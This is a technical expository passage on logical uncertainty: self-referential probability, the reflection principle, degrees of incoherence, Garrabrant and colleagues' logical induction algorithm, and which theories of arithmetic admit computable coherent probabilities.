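Dai anticipated the objection that the mistakes become extremely rare, and proposed a sequence with much shorter runs that has the same effect. Yudkowsky's bound still holds in these games because it is about the accuracy of forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent earns as much as someone who has proved something about the sequence. The discussion ended without Yudkowsky replying to this example.

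### Moving up a language

Demski's first reaction to the Berry argument was that x is ill-defined. He appealed to the hierarchy of languages that follows from Tarski's theorem about truth. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay Demski later co-wrote, explains that we need a richer language to talk about truth in a given language. For example, we can define truth in arithmetic by using set theory, but defining truth in set theory requires a further language. Demski thought that x had no place in this hierarchy because it refers to all the levels at once.

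Dai replied that x refers only to P. If we can define P at one level, we can define x and the rival prior P′ at most one level higher. A problem arises only if we try to talk about all well-defined priors together. Demski agreed that he had meant this, and that it leaves an easy way to defeat any particular prior someone proposes.

Dai found a different problematic x for each prior, rather than the single x he had wanted that would be a problem for all of them, just as each algorithm in an earlier section had its own diagonal program. Demski also fell short of what he had wanted, because he had to accept that a language with a hierarchy above it cannot define a prior that adequately handles everything we can describe. He thought that any real solution to the older paradoxes of self-reference would also solve Dai's.

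Moving up is sometimes unnecessary. If a formula of arithmetic defines the agent's probabilities, as it does for the assignments that Mercier and colleagues construct, then arithmetic can also define x and express statements about those probabilities.

### A sentence that the agent cannot price

Let G be the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 1/2". We can write G in arithmetic using the same kind of self-reference as in the diagonal program.

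Suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G a probability below 1/2, it is certain that G is true, because that is what G states, so it must give G a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more, it is certain that G is false, so it must give G a probability of 0. Coherence therefore rules out every probability the agent could give G.

A bookmaker can profit from any price the agent sets on a ticket that pays a dollar if G is true. If the price is 40 cents, he buys a ticket from the agent and collects the dollar, because a price below 50 cents makes G true. If the price is 60 cents, G is false, so he sells the agent a ticket that never pays. He makes at least 50 cents either way, and he can choose his bet from the price alone, without first searching for a proof.

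Coherence alone doesn't lead to a contradiction. The completion that Mercier and colleagues build gives every statement a probability of 0 or 1, and it is coherent even though it makes the agent certain of something false about its own probability for G. If that probability is 1, G is false, but the agent is certain that the probability is below 1/2. If it is 0, G is true, but the agent is certain that the probability is at least 1/2. The post *self-referential probability theory*, on the mailing list where Dai had presented his argument, makes a related point. The ordinary liar paradox relies on the rule that a sentence is true exactly when what it claims is the case. We can't replace "is true" with "has probability 1" in that rule, because a sentence can be true without the agent being certain of it.

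But even much less than exact self-knowledge can make an agent incoherent. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers an agent that is certain of everything its theory of its own probabilities proves. Suppose we add the principle that whenever the agent is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain. Let λ be the sentence "the agent is not certain of λ", and suppose the agent is certain of λ. By the new principle, it is certain that it is certain of λ. It also knows that if it is certain of λ, then λ is false. So it must be certain of both λ and its negation, which is incoherent. The theory therefore proves that the agent is not certain of λ, which is λ itself, so the agent must be certain of λ, a contradiction.

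### Knowing one's probabilities approximately

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that the contradiction disappears if the agent knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. They developed the idea at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

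Their reflection principle applies to every statement A and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

So if the agent's probability for A is 0.7, the agent is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and also that it is between 0.69999 and 0.70001. But the agent need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

That freedom is enough to handle G. If P(G) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(G) was between 0.3 and 0.45, and so that G was true, which would make P(G) 1 instead of 0.4. If P(G) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that G was false, which would make P(G) 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2. The agent is then certain that P(G) is between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but the principle doesn't require it to be certain whether P(G) is below 1/2. It can give probability 1/2 to P(G) being slightly below 1/2, and so give G probability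 1/2, as required.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses a threshold of 30%. The agent thinks its probability has about a 30% chance of being slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance of being slightly over. The difference must be smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, because the agent is certain that its probability is within every such fraction of 0.3. This is possible because some of the models over which the agent spreads its probability contain nonstandard fractions that differ from 0.3 by an infinitely small amount.

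*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that such probabilities exist for all sentences at once, which uses a fixed-point theorem. The idea is easiest to see for G alone. Suppose the agent believes that its probability for G is r, give or take an infinitely small amount. If r is below 1/2, it should give G a probability of 1. If r is above 1/2, it should give G a probability of 0. If r is exactly 1/2, any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. On a graph, this is a line that runs along the top until r reaches 1/2, drops vertically to the bottom, and continues along it. A solution is a point where the probability the agent should give equals r, and the vertical part contains one at 1/2. For an agent with exact self-knowledge, the graph has only the two horizontal parts, and neither contains a solution.

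The proof for infinitely many sentences uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that allow a range of outputs. The theorem guarantees that a solution exists but gives no method for finding one, so Yudkowsky calls the result nonconstructive. If the theory includes Peano arithmetic, the solution can't be computed, because no coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic is computable.

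### A threat that depends on disbelief

The reflection principle also covers a mugger who says he will kill his prisoners only if the agent thinks it sufficiently unlikely that he will. Let K be the statement that he kills them, and suppose he does if he is sincere and the agent gives K a probability below some threshold t. Let s be the probability that he is sincere, and assume that s doesn't depend on the agent's probability for K.

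If s is below t, there is no paradox. The agent gives K a probability of s, and because this is below the threshold, the mugger kills them if he is sincere. If s is above t, giving K a probability of s would mean that he spares them, while giving it 0 would mean that he kills them if he is sincere. An agent with exact self-knowledge therefore has no coherent answer, but one with approximate self-knowledge can give K a probability of exactly t. K's probability is always the smaller of s and t, so the self-reference never makes the threat more probable than the mugger's sincerity.

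### What approximate self-knowledge leaves out

The agent satisfies the reflection principle, but it can't be certain that it does. The *Walkthrough* notes that if the agent gave probability 1 to the general statement of the principle, we could derive a contradiction. A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that the agent can't even give a positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of the principle.

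One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the proof doesn't show that the language can define the probabilities themselves, and suspected that the proof relied on a richer language. Another thought that the principle was too weak because it works in only one direction. A coauthor of the paper replied that we can recover most of the other direction. If the agent gives any positive probability to the statement "P(A) is between a and b, inclusive", that statement is true. The agent does lose the ability to make exact statements, such as that P(A) is exactly 70%. He considered this a small loss, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

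A third reader described a decision that the agent can get wrong. Let G now be the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.1", so its probability is 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, and option B pays $5. A seems to be worth $9, since G is 90% likely to be false. But the reader found probabilities that appear to satisfy the principle and make the agent certain that it will choose B. Choosing A then has probability 0, and the principle doesn't constrain what the agent believes would happen if it did so. The agent can believe that G would probably be true, which makes A look worse than B. So it chooses B, as it was certain it would. An agent can therefore have consistent beliefs about its own probabilities and still choose badly.

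### Prices that an algorithm can find

A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets prices for statements each day so that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. It deals with such sentences in a similar way, but its prices are computable. Suppose there is a series of sentences, one for each day, and the sentence for day n is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". *Logical Induction* proves that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows.

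If the prices instead kept settling at 70 cents, the sentences would always be true, and traders who noticed this would buy them and push the price up. At 90 cents, the sentences would always be false, and traders would sell. Near 80 cents, the price is sometimes slightly below the threshold and sometimes at or slightly above it, in no pattern that an efficient trader can detect. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%, so someone who always buys a ticket at 80 cents roughly breaks even.

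*Logical Induction* compares this to a situation where a friend with an accurate brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, you should become less confident, and vice versa, until your probability is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

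The inductor's knowledge of its own prices is also approximate. If today's price for some statement is well within the range of 60 to 70 cents, the inductor learns to be almost certain that the price is in that range. It may remain unsure when the price is near either edge, but the zone of uncertainty shrinks over time. The inductor also assigns probabilities to sentences about its future prices, such as "the price of this sentence on some future day will be below 50 cents". If it assumes that the future price will be exactly 50 cents, it gives the sentence a probability close to 0, because the sentence would then be false. If it assumes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of about 1/2.

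The theorem requires the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price, so he can't switch from buying at 79.999999 cents to selling at 80. A bookmaker who isn't bound by that rule and can read the price to enough decimal places can make that switch and still earn at least 20 cents on every ticket.

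## Can an agent get by with probabilities that are only approximately coherent?

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Under the theory of coherent probability, the person must compute the digit first, because any price but the correct one is incoherent. This is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

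Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the problem also affects bets on physical events. Suppose a statistician bets on whether a point chosen at random inside a circle lands in a square inscribed in it. She has a definite probability, 2/π, but if she knows only that pi begins 3.14159, she can only work out that it is between 0.636618 and 0.636621. She therefore can't tell whether 63.662 cents is too much for a ticket that pays a dollar if the point lands in the square. That price is too high by about two hundred-thousandths of a cent.

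Since no algorithm computes coherent probabilities for arithmetic, any real agent that assigns a probability to every statement in its language is incoherent somewhere. It may still be able to limit the harm this causes.

### No mathematics left to do

When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, his proof seemed to be a reason for more confidence that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. In *Bayesianism in Math*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021) argues that standard probability theory cannot account for this increase in confidence.

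A coherent agent already gives every theorem probability 1, and conditioning on something certain changes nothing. If the axioms settle a conjecture, its probability is already 0 or 1. If they don't, its probability can be in between, but no theorem can change it. Zhang's theorem therefore can't change an ideal Bayesian's opinion of the conjecture. Such an agent has no need to do mathematics, and Shalizi concludes that it is a very bad model of a mathematician.

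One possible solution he considers is to give probabilities only to statements that are easy to derive or refute. We could then bound the probability of a harder conjecture, since it is at least that of any easy statement that implies the conjecture and at most that of any easy statement the conjecture implies. But the easy statements all have probability 0 or 1, so until somebody settles the conjecture, the bounds are 0 and 1.

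Shalizi's argument works against any agent that starts with coherent probabilities and changes them only by conditioning. It doesn't rule out an agent whose probabilities change because it has had longer to think. But someone who proposes such an agent has to say what rules its probabilities follow. Shalizi complains that the philosopher David Corfield, who rejects logical omniscience, never gives any.

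### Weaker rules

Several philosophers have proposed weaker rules for coherence. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested that an agent's probabilities should have to respect an implication only after the agent has proved it. If A implies B but the agent hasn't proved this, it may give A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.4. *Logical Induction* objects that this rule doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when the agent needs them.

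Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal, which keeps only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", addressed a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, yet they counted it strongly in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian could not have done so at that point, because it would have taken the anomaly into account from the start. Garber thought giving up logical omniscience might help, since an agent could then discover that a theory implies something it already knew.

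Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 restricting the rules of inference so that logically equivalent statements don't automatically get the same probability. Bruno de Finetti held in 1974 that an agent that prices tickets on A and on B must also price any bundle of these tickets consistently, but doesn't need a price for a ticket on "A and B".

Seidenfeld and colleagues think that most of these rules are still too strict, because nobody knows everything the rules require. Garber's agent, for example, must recognise everything that a truth table can establish, but the truth table for a statement built from 100 simpler ones has about 10^30 lines. Hacking's approach avoids this by letting the agent decide which possibilities to consider, but then it is unclear what would count as incoherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues also complain that none of the proposals explains how the agent should make decisions.

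Another strategy keeps the rules but hides information from the agent, using an assistant that the statistician I. J. Good called the Statistician's Stooge. In the example with the circle, the stooge picks random points and tells the statistician only how many land in a certain region, without saying that the region is the inscribed square. The statistician can then be coherently uncertain about the region's size. After 10^16 points, she is more than 99.9% sure that the probability of a hit is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The stooge, who knows that this probability is 2/π, infers that the sixth decimal of pi is almost certainly 2. But every mathematical question needs a suitable substitute, and there is no general recipe for finding one.

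### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues allow an agent to be incoherent and measure by how much. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and exactly one will happen. An agent that rounds each probability to 0.33 will sell, for 33 cents each, three tickets that pay a dollar if their outcome happens. It collects 99 cents and pays out a dollar, so it is certain to lose a cent. An agent that rounds to ten decimal places loses only a ten-billionth of a dollar, but de Finetti's standard counts both agents as incoherent and doesn't distinguish between them.

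A bookmaker can double an agent's sure loss by doubling every bet, so the size of the loss is not a good measure by itself. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide it by an "escrow", an amount that grows in proportion to the bets. The agent from the first section pays 60 cents for a ticket on "program P halts" and 60 cents for one on "program P never halts", so it is certain to lose 20 cents. If the escrow is the most that the agent could lose on the two tickets taken separately, it is $1.20, and the rate of loss is 1/6. If it is the most that the bookmaker could lose, calculated the same way, it is 80 cents, and the rate is 1/4. A neutral version uses the total stakes, a dollar on each ticket, and gives a rate of 1/10.

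For a single price on a mathematical constant, the neutral rate is the difference between the price and the constant. Suppose a ticket pays as many dollars as the sixth decimal of pi, and the agent thinks all ten digits are equally likely, so its fair price is $4.50. The ticket actually pays $2, so the rate is 2.5. If the agent does some calculation and lowers its price to $2.10, the rate falls to 0.1.

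By this measure, an incoherent agent can reason without becoming more incoherent. Suppose it prices $1 bets on three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, at 20, 30 and 40 cents. The prices are incoherent because they add up to 90 cents instead of a dollar. If someone offers the agent a $1 bet on the third outcome that is cancelled if the second happens, it can use the ordinary formula for conditional probability and pay 40/(20 + 40) of a dollar, or about 67 cents. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that pricing the bet this way never increases the agent's rate of loss.

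They also prove that an agent can sometimes reduce its incoherence by learning from data. Instead of relying on the stooge, the statistician with the circle can start with an incoherent spread of probability over the possible values of 2/π and update it as random points land inside or outside the square. Her probabilities converge on the correct value, and the neutral rate converges to 0. But this method needs an endless supply of random samples that bear on the question, and nobody has such a supply for whether a particular program halts. An agent can use the measure to see how bad its prices are, but not to find good ones for all of arithmetic.

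### A market in statements

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, gives an algorithm for assigning approximately coherent probabilities. It treats probabilities as prices, as de Finetti did, but requires only that a bookmaker with limited computing power cannot exploit them.

Each day, the agent publishes a price for every statement. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell shares at that price. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list could contain every statement with a Peano arithmetic proof of at most n characters.

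A trader is a program that writes a set of orders each day. Each order specifies how many shares of a statement to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader doesn't need to know whether the statement is true. For example, it could compare the prices of A and "not not A", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The size of an order must change continuously with the prices. The trader must also be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to write the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^3.

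We judge whether a trader is winning by valuing its shares in every "plausible world". A plausible world assigns true or false to every statement, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on the day's list of proved statements true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses in these worlds never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

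For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day. Its possible losses would grow only until the theorem prover proved the statement. After that, each share would be worth a dollar in every plausible world, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from shares that are never settled. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. This avoids the problem with tickets on distant digits of Omega, which seemed worthless because they might never pay.

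The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books because it applies only to efficient traders and allows each of them to win a limited amount.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, then chooses prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

First, the algorithm needs a list of efficient traders. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program is fast enough, so this one lists every pair of a program and a time limit, such as n^3 steps on day n. A program that doesn't produce valid orders in time makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list.

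Next, the algorithm gives the traders budgets. For each trader, it makes one version that can lose at most $1, another that can lose at most $2, and so on. If an order could take a version over its budget in some plausible world, it scales the order down.

The kth trader joins on day k. The algorithm multiplies the orders from that trader's version with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b), then adds up all the orders to form one combined trader. The combined trader can never lose more than $2, because the budgets multiplied by these weights add up to $2.

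Finally, the algorithm sets the day's prices. Suppose the combined trader buys 7 − 10x shares of a statement at a price of x dollars, where a negative number means selling. The trader doesn't trade at 70 cents, so the algorithm chooses that price. If the trader buys two shares whatever the price, the algorithm chooses a dollar, because a share bought at that price can't make a profit.

With many statements, the combined trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. To show that they do, take a rule that raises the price of everything the trader would buy and lowers the price of everything it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The orders change continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only statements priced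 at $1 and sells only statements priced at $0. The algorithm then tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

It follows that no efficient trader exploits the market. Suppose the third trader on the list always risks less than $5. The combined trader gives its orders a weight of 1/2^8, or 1/256. If the third trader were $768 ahead in some plausible world, on the day it joins or later, the combined trader would be ahead by at least $768/256 − $2, or $1, which is impossible. So from the day it joins, the third trader is always less than $768 ahead.

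### What the prices are like

*Logical Induction* derives the properties of these prices by describing traders that would exploit any market without them.

The price of each statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and repeat this forever.

The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the theorem prover had proved it and gain 10 cents each time. If A and B were incompatible and the price of "A or B" didn't approach the sum of their prices, a trader could compare a share of "A or B" with one share each of A and B, buy whichever was cheaper, and sell the other.

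The limiting price of an independent statement is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose it fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, and never spend more than a dollar. The axioms don't refute the statement, so there is always a plausible world in which it is true and each share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains would therefore be unlimited. If the shortest program that prints an unrefuted statement has k bits, the statement's limiting price is at least C/2^k, where C is a positive constant.

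Convergence to coherent values isn't difficult by itself, and an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski also achieves it. Logical inductors stand out for how they handle patterns before any proof is available. Suppose a program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general and the program takes an enormous time to run. The day-n price of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the theorem prover needs far more than n days to confirm the statement. The prices of the three separate outputs needn't be accurate on day n, but their sum also approaches a dollar.

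If there is no pattern to find, the prices approach the observed frequency. For example, take the digits of pi at positions that grow so fast that no efficient trader can compute the digits in time. If such traders also can't predict these digits, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches ten cents. Ten cents is incoherent, but it is the sensible answer to Savage's bet for a reasoner who can't yet compute the digit.

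A sensible probability can look wrong in hindsight. *Logical Induction* describes a sequence in which the first statement depends on one remote digit of pi, the next ten on another, the next hundred on a third, and so on. Each statement is true if its digit is even. An agent that can't predict these digits should give every statement a probability of 1/2, and a logical inductor's prices approach 1/2. But if the digit for a group of a billion statements turns out to be even, the agent will have given 1/2 to a billion true statements in a row.

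An earlier paper with Garrabrant as first author, *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a weaker standard for prices like these. It requires three things:

- the price of a contradiction approaches 0;
- if an efficient method lists statements each of which provably implies the next, the price of the nth statement on day n converges;
- if an efficient method lists triples of statements, and the axioms prove that exactly one statement in each triple is true, the sum of the nth triple's prices on day n approaches 1.

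These conditions are enough to make the limit coherent, and every logical inductor satisfies them.

### Programs that halt and programs that don't

*Logical Induction* proves three results about whether programs halt. They apply to lists of programs that an efficient algorithm can generate, however long the programs themselves run.

1. If every program on the list halts, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches 1.
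2. If Peano arithmetic proves that each program on the list never halts, that price approaches 0.
3. If no program on the list halts, but Peano arithmetic may be unable to prove it, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n approaches 0, for any computable function f.

An agent could easily get the first result alone by setting every price to a dollar. The achievement is getting the first two together, often long before anyone could run the programs or find the proofs.

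The third result applies to Q, the program that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction. "Q halts" is independent of the axioms, so its limiting price is above 0, even though Q runs forever. But if f(n) is a tower of n threes, the price of "Q halts within f(n) steps" on day n approaches 0 as n grows. The agent still thinks Q might halt, but stops expecting it to do so within any number of steps that an algorithm can compute. An agent described earlier had the same odd combination of beliefs because it put some probability on a model with nonstandard numbers.

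A logical inductor therefore violates the Gaifman condition, under which "Q halts" would have probability 0. This violation is unavoidable, because a coherent agent that satisfies the condition is certain of every truth of arithmetic, and no algorithm's guesses converge to those probabilities.

### Wrong every day, coherent in the limit

None of this conflicts with the proof that every algorithm badly misprices some halting program or some program that provably runs forever. That proof applies to each day's prices separately. One diagonal program does the opposite of what the day 100 prices imply, and another does the same for day 101.

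The prices are incoherent partly because the algorithm lists only finitely many statements each day and gives all the others a price of 0. If neither A nor "not A" is on today's list, a bookmaker can take a share of each for nothing and be certain of a dollar. Even listed statements may have inconsistent prices. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which, on day 17, the price of B is one cent and the price of "A and B" is 12 cents. The usual formula would then make A 1,200% likely given B, so the paper caps conditional probabilities at 100%.

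The prices can be coherent in the limit even when a program is designed to defeat the whole sequence. Let e be a program that computes the price of "e halts" for day 1, day 2 and so on, and halts as soon as it finds one below 50 cents. If e halts, that day's price was too low, but the agent can still change its price afterward. Peano arithmetic proves that e halts, and the price later rises to a dollar. If e never halts, the price is at least 50 cents every day. The axioms then can't prove that e runs forever, since the price would otherwise fall to 0. The statement "e halts" is therefore independent, so a limiting price of 50 cents or more is coherent even though the statement is false.

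The limiting prices themselves are coherent, so no algorithm computes them, although an agent can compute the prices for any given day.

### The costs

*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. Its running time depends on details that the paper leaves open, but the search for prices alone would be infeasible, since 100 statements priced in whole cents have more than 10^200 possible lists of prices. The protection against traders is also weak in practice. With $5 at risk, the third trader on the list could get at most $768 ahead, but the same calculation gives a limit of about 10^32 dollars for the hundredth trader.

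Even with faster computers, we couldn't always know when a price is close to its limit, because no algorithm can compute how long to wait for each price, just as with the completion procedure earlier. *Logical Induction* proves this even for theorems, whose prices must approach a dollar. If we could compute how long a theorem's price may stay low, we could recognise non-theorems by finding prices that stayed low for longer, but no algorithm can recognise every non-theorem.

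The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices on day 23 to 0, or change its prices arbitrarily on the first trillion days. The theorems therefore give an agent that has to act on day 23 no guarantee about that day's price for the statement it cares about.

Savage's question about how much thinking is worthwhile also remains open. A logical inductor doesn't select which statements to work on. If someone offers the agent a bet on one digit of pi, the algorithm can't concentrate on that digit, or stop once its probability is accurate enough to decide whether to take the bet.

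### Conditioning on infinitely many axioms

Before this work, Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, had found a limit on what even an uncomputable agent can do. He considered functions that give a probability to every statement s relative to every consistent theory T, written P(s | T), and required three things of them:

1. If T proves that exactly one of several statements is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
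2. P(s and r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T with r added).
3. If s implies everything in T, then adding T to what the agent already accepts doesn't make s less probable.

No such function assigns probability 1 only to statements the theory proves. The proof starts with a statement s that logic alone neither proves nor refutes, then adds axioms that are evidence against s but don't refute it.

Suppose s has probability 1/2, and let r be another statement that s doesn't settle. At least one of "s and r" and "s and not r" has at most half the probability of s. Suppose it is "s and r", with probability 1/4. Adding the axiom "if s, then r" rules out "s and not r", which also had probability 1/4, so the probability of s falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. The odds on s were 1 to 1 and are now 1 to 2. Repeating this with a new r at least halves the odds each time, so after ten steps they are at most 1 to 1,024.

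Let T* be the theory that contains all the axioms from infinitely many such steps. "Not s" implies every one of them, since "if s, then r" is true whenever s is false. By the third condition, "not s" is therefore at least as probable given T* as it was after any finite number of steps. So "not s" has probability 1 given T*. But T* doesn't prove "not s", because s left each r open.

Garrabrant asked whether the theorem still holds without the third condition. A commenter derived that condition from the other two, but Garrabrant replied that the derivation works only for finite theories, and T* is infinite.

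Another commenter, János Kramár, disputed that a good conditional probability has to handle a theory like T*, since probably no algorithm can list its axioms. Benya Fallenstein answered that we can choose the statements r in a simple, regular way, so the only obstacle to listing the axioms is that we can't compute whether the agent finds "s and r" or "s and not r" less likely. Fallenstein found that worrying, because an agent should be able to reason about computations longer than its own.

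Logical inductors fit Kramár's view. If an algorithm can list the axioms of a theory that is consistent with Peano arithmetic, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all the axioms being true together, even if there are infinitely many of them. An agent can therefore condition on the axioms of set theory, assuming they are consistent, and the resulting prices again form a logical inductor. But if we build T* from the limiting prices, the probability of s given more and more of the axioms of T* falls to 0. That couldn't happen if an algorithm could list T*, because s and all the axioms together would then have a positive probability. So no algorithm can list this T*, and the inductor's guarantees don't extend to it.

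## Which limits on what may be asserted would make the probabilities computable?

A logical inductor covers the whole language of arithmetic but is not exactly coherent on any given day. An agent could instead insist on exact coherence and refuse to assign probabilities to some of the statements the mugger might make. This defence works only if an algorithm can compute coherent probabilities for the remaining statements and the agent can recognise which statements those are. The restriction must also exclude the ordinary threat to kill 3^^^^3 people, because excluding statements about the digits of Omega helps the agent little if that threat is still allowed.

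### The exact boundary

A theory has a computable coherent assignment of probabilities if and only if it has a computable completion. A completion is a consistent extension of the theory that settles every statement, and it is computable if an algorithm can tell which statements belong to it.

A completion is itself a coherent assignment of 0s and 1s, so any computable completion is a computable coherent assignment. Conversely, the leftmost-path construction that Mercier and colleagues use for Peano arithmetic works for any theory and turns a computable coherent assignment into a computable completion.

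A theory passes this test if it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether the theory proves any given statement. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (Visser, 2022) cites a theorem of Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson that every decidable theory has a computable completion. Accepting A rules out B exactly when the theory proves "if A, then not B", and for a decidable theory an algorithm can check that. The earlier procedure for building a completion therefore never has to wait to see whether a refutation will appear.

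An undecidable theory can also allow computable coherent probabilities. Visser gives an example he credits to Putnam. The language has no vocabulary except logic and the equals sign, but it can still express how many things exist, for instance "there are exactly three things". Programs are numbered from 1, and for each program n that halts, the theory has the axiom "there are not exactly n things". An algorithm that decided what this theory proves would solve the halting problem. But adding the assumption that there are infinitely many things completes the theory, and an algorithm can then decide every statement in the language. So an agent that is certain that infinitely many things exist can compute coherent probabilities even though it can't compute what its theory proves. If it instead gave every finite number of things a positive probability, it would be incoherent, because some programs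 halt and the axioms rule out the corresponding numbers.

### How much arithmetic is too much

A theory can describe general computation if it has a formula for every property of numbers that an algorithm can check. The theory must prove the formula for each number that has the property and refute it for each number that doesn't. *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (Cheng, 2019) cites another theorem of Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson, which implies that no consistent theory with this ability has a computable completion.

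Suppose, for contradiction, that C is a computable completion of the theory, and let F0, F1, F2 and so on be all the formulas with one blank for a number. We call a number n "rejected" if C contains the negation of Fn(n), the statement we get by putting n in the blank of Fn. An algorithm can check whether a number is rejected, so some formula on the list, Fk, expresses this property. If k is rejected, the theory proves Fk(k), so C contains Fk(k) and k is not rejected. If k is not rejected, the theory refutes Fk(k), so C contains its negation and k is rejected. Both cases are contradictory, so C can't exist.

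Even a weak theory of arithmetic can lack a computable completion. Robinson's arithmetic is an example. It has seven axioms and no rule of induction, and Cheng notes that it can't prove that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). If we remove any one of the seven axioms, the remaining six do have a computable completion.

Suppose we remove the axiom that zero is not the successor of any number. The other six hold in a world whose only number is 0, with 0 as its own successor. We can decide any statement about this world by putting 0 in place of every variable. The resulting probabilities are computable and coherent relative to the six axioms, but they make the agent certain that 2 + 2 = 5.

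Adding axioms doesn't help either. According to *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022), every consistent extension of the weak theory R has the strong form of inseparability described earlier for Peano arithmetic, if an algorithm can list the extension's axioms.

### Addition without multiplication

In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable. This theory proves or disproves every statement in its language, so it has exactly one coherent assignment of probabilities, which an algorithm can compute. Arithmetic with multiplication but no addition is also decidable, but arithmetic with both is not.

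We can decide a statement about addition by removing "every" and "some" one at a time. An example is the statement that for every y, there is an x such that y = x + x or y = x + x + 1. We can replace "there is an x such that y = x + x" with "y leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2", and the other half with "y leaves remainder 1". The statement then becomes "every number leaves remainder 0 or 1", which we can decide by checking the two possible remainders. Similar replacements work for any statement in the language.

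The agent also needs a way to talk about the mugger. Let K be the statement that he will kill his prisoners if refused. We add K to the language as a single unit with probability p. We find the probability of a statement containing K by deciding it twice, once with K true and once with K false. For example, "if K, then 1 + 1 = 3" is false if K is true and true if K is false, so its probability is 1 − p. The language doesn't have to include the number of victims, because the agent can consider that number when working out how bad K would be. All the probabilities are therefore computable and coherent, and the agent can still represent the ordinary threat.

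Scientific vocabulary is harder to add. No consistent extension of Presburger's theory in its own language can express Peano arithmetic, as Visser notes, but an extension with a single new predicate can. Suppose a camera photographs a falling ball at regular intervals against a ruler, and the predicate is true of the marks where the ball appears. In suitable units, these marks are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, by Galileo's law of falling bodies. We can state this law using only addition. The ball's first two marks are 0 and 1, another always follows, and if a, b and c are consecutive marks of the ball, then a + c = b + b + 2.

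The law lets us define multiplication. The square of x is the mark that comes before a gap of 2x + 1, and x × y is half of (x + y)² − x² − y². For 3 × 4, this gives half of 49 − 9 − 16, or 12. Adding the law to the theory of addition therefore produces a theory that can describe general computation and has no computable completion.

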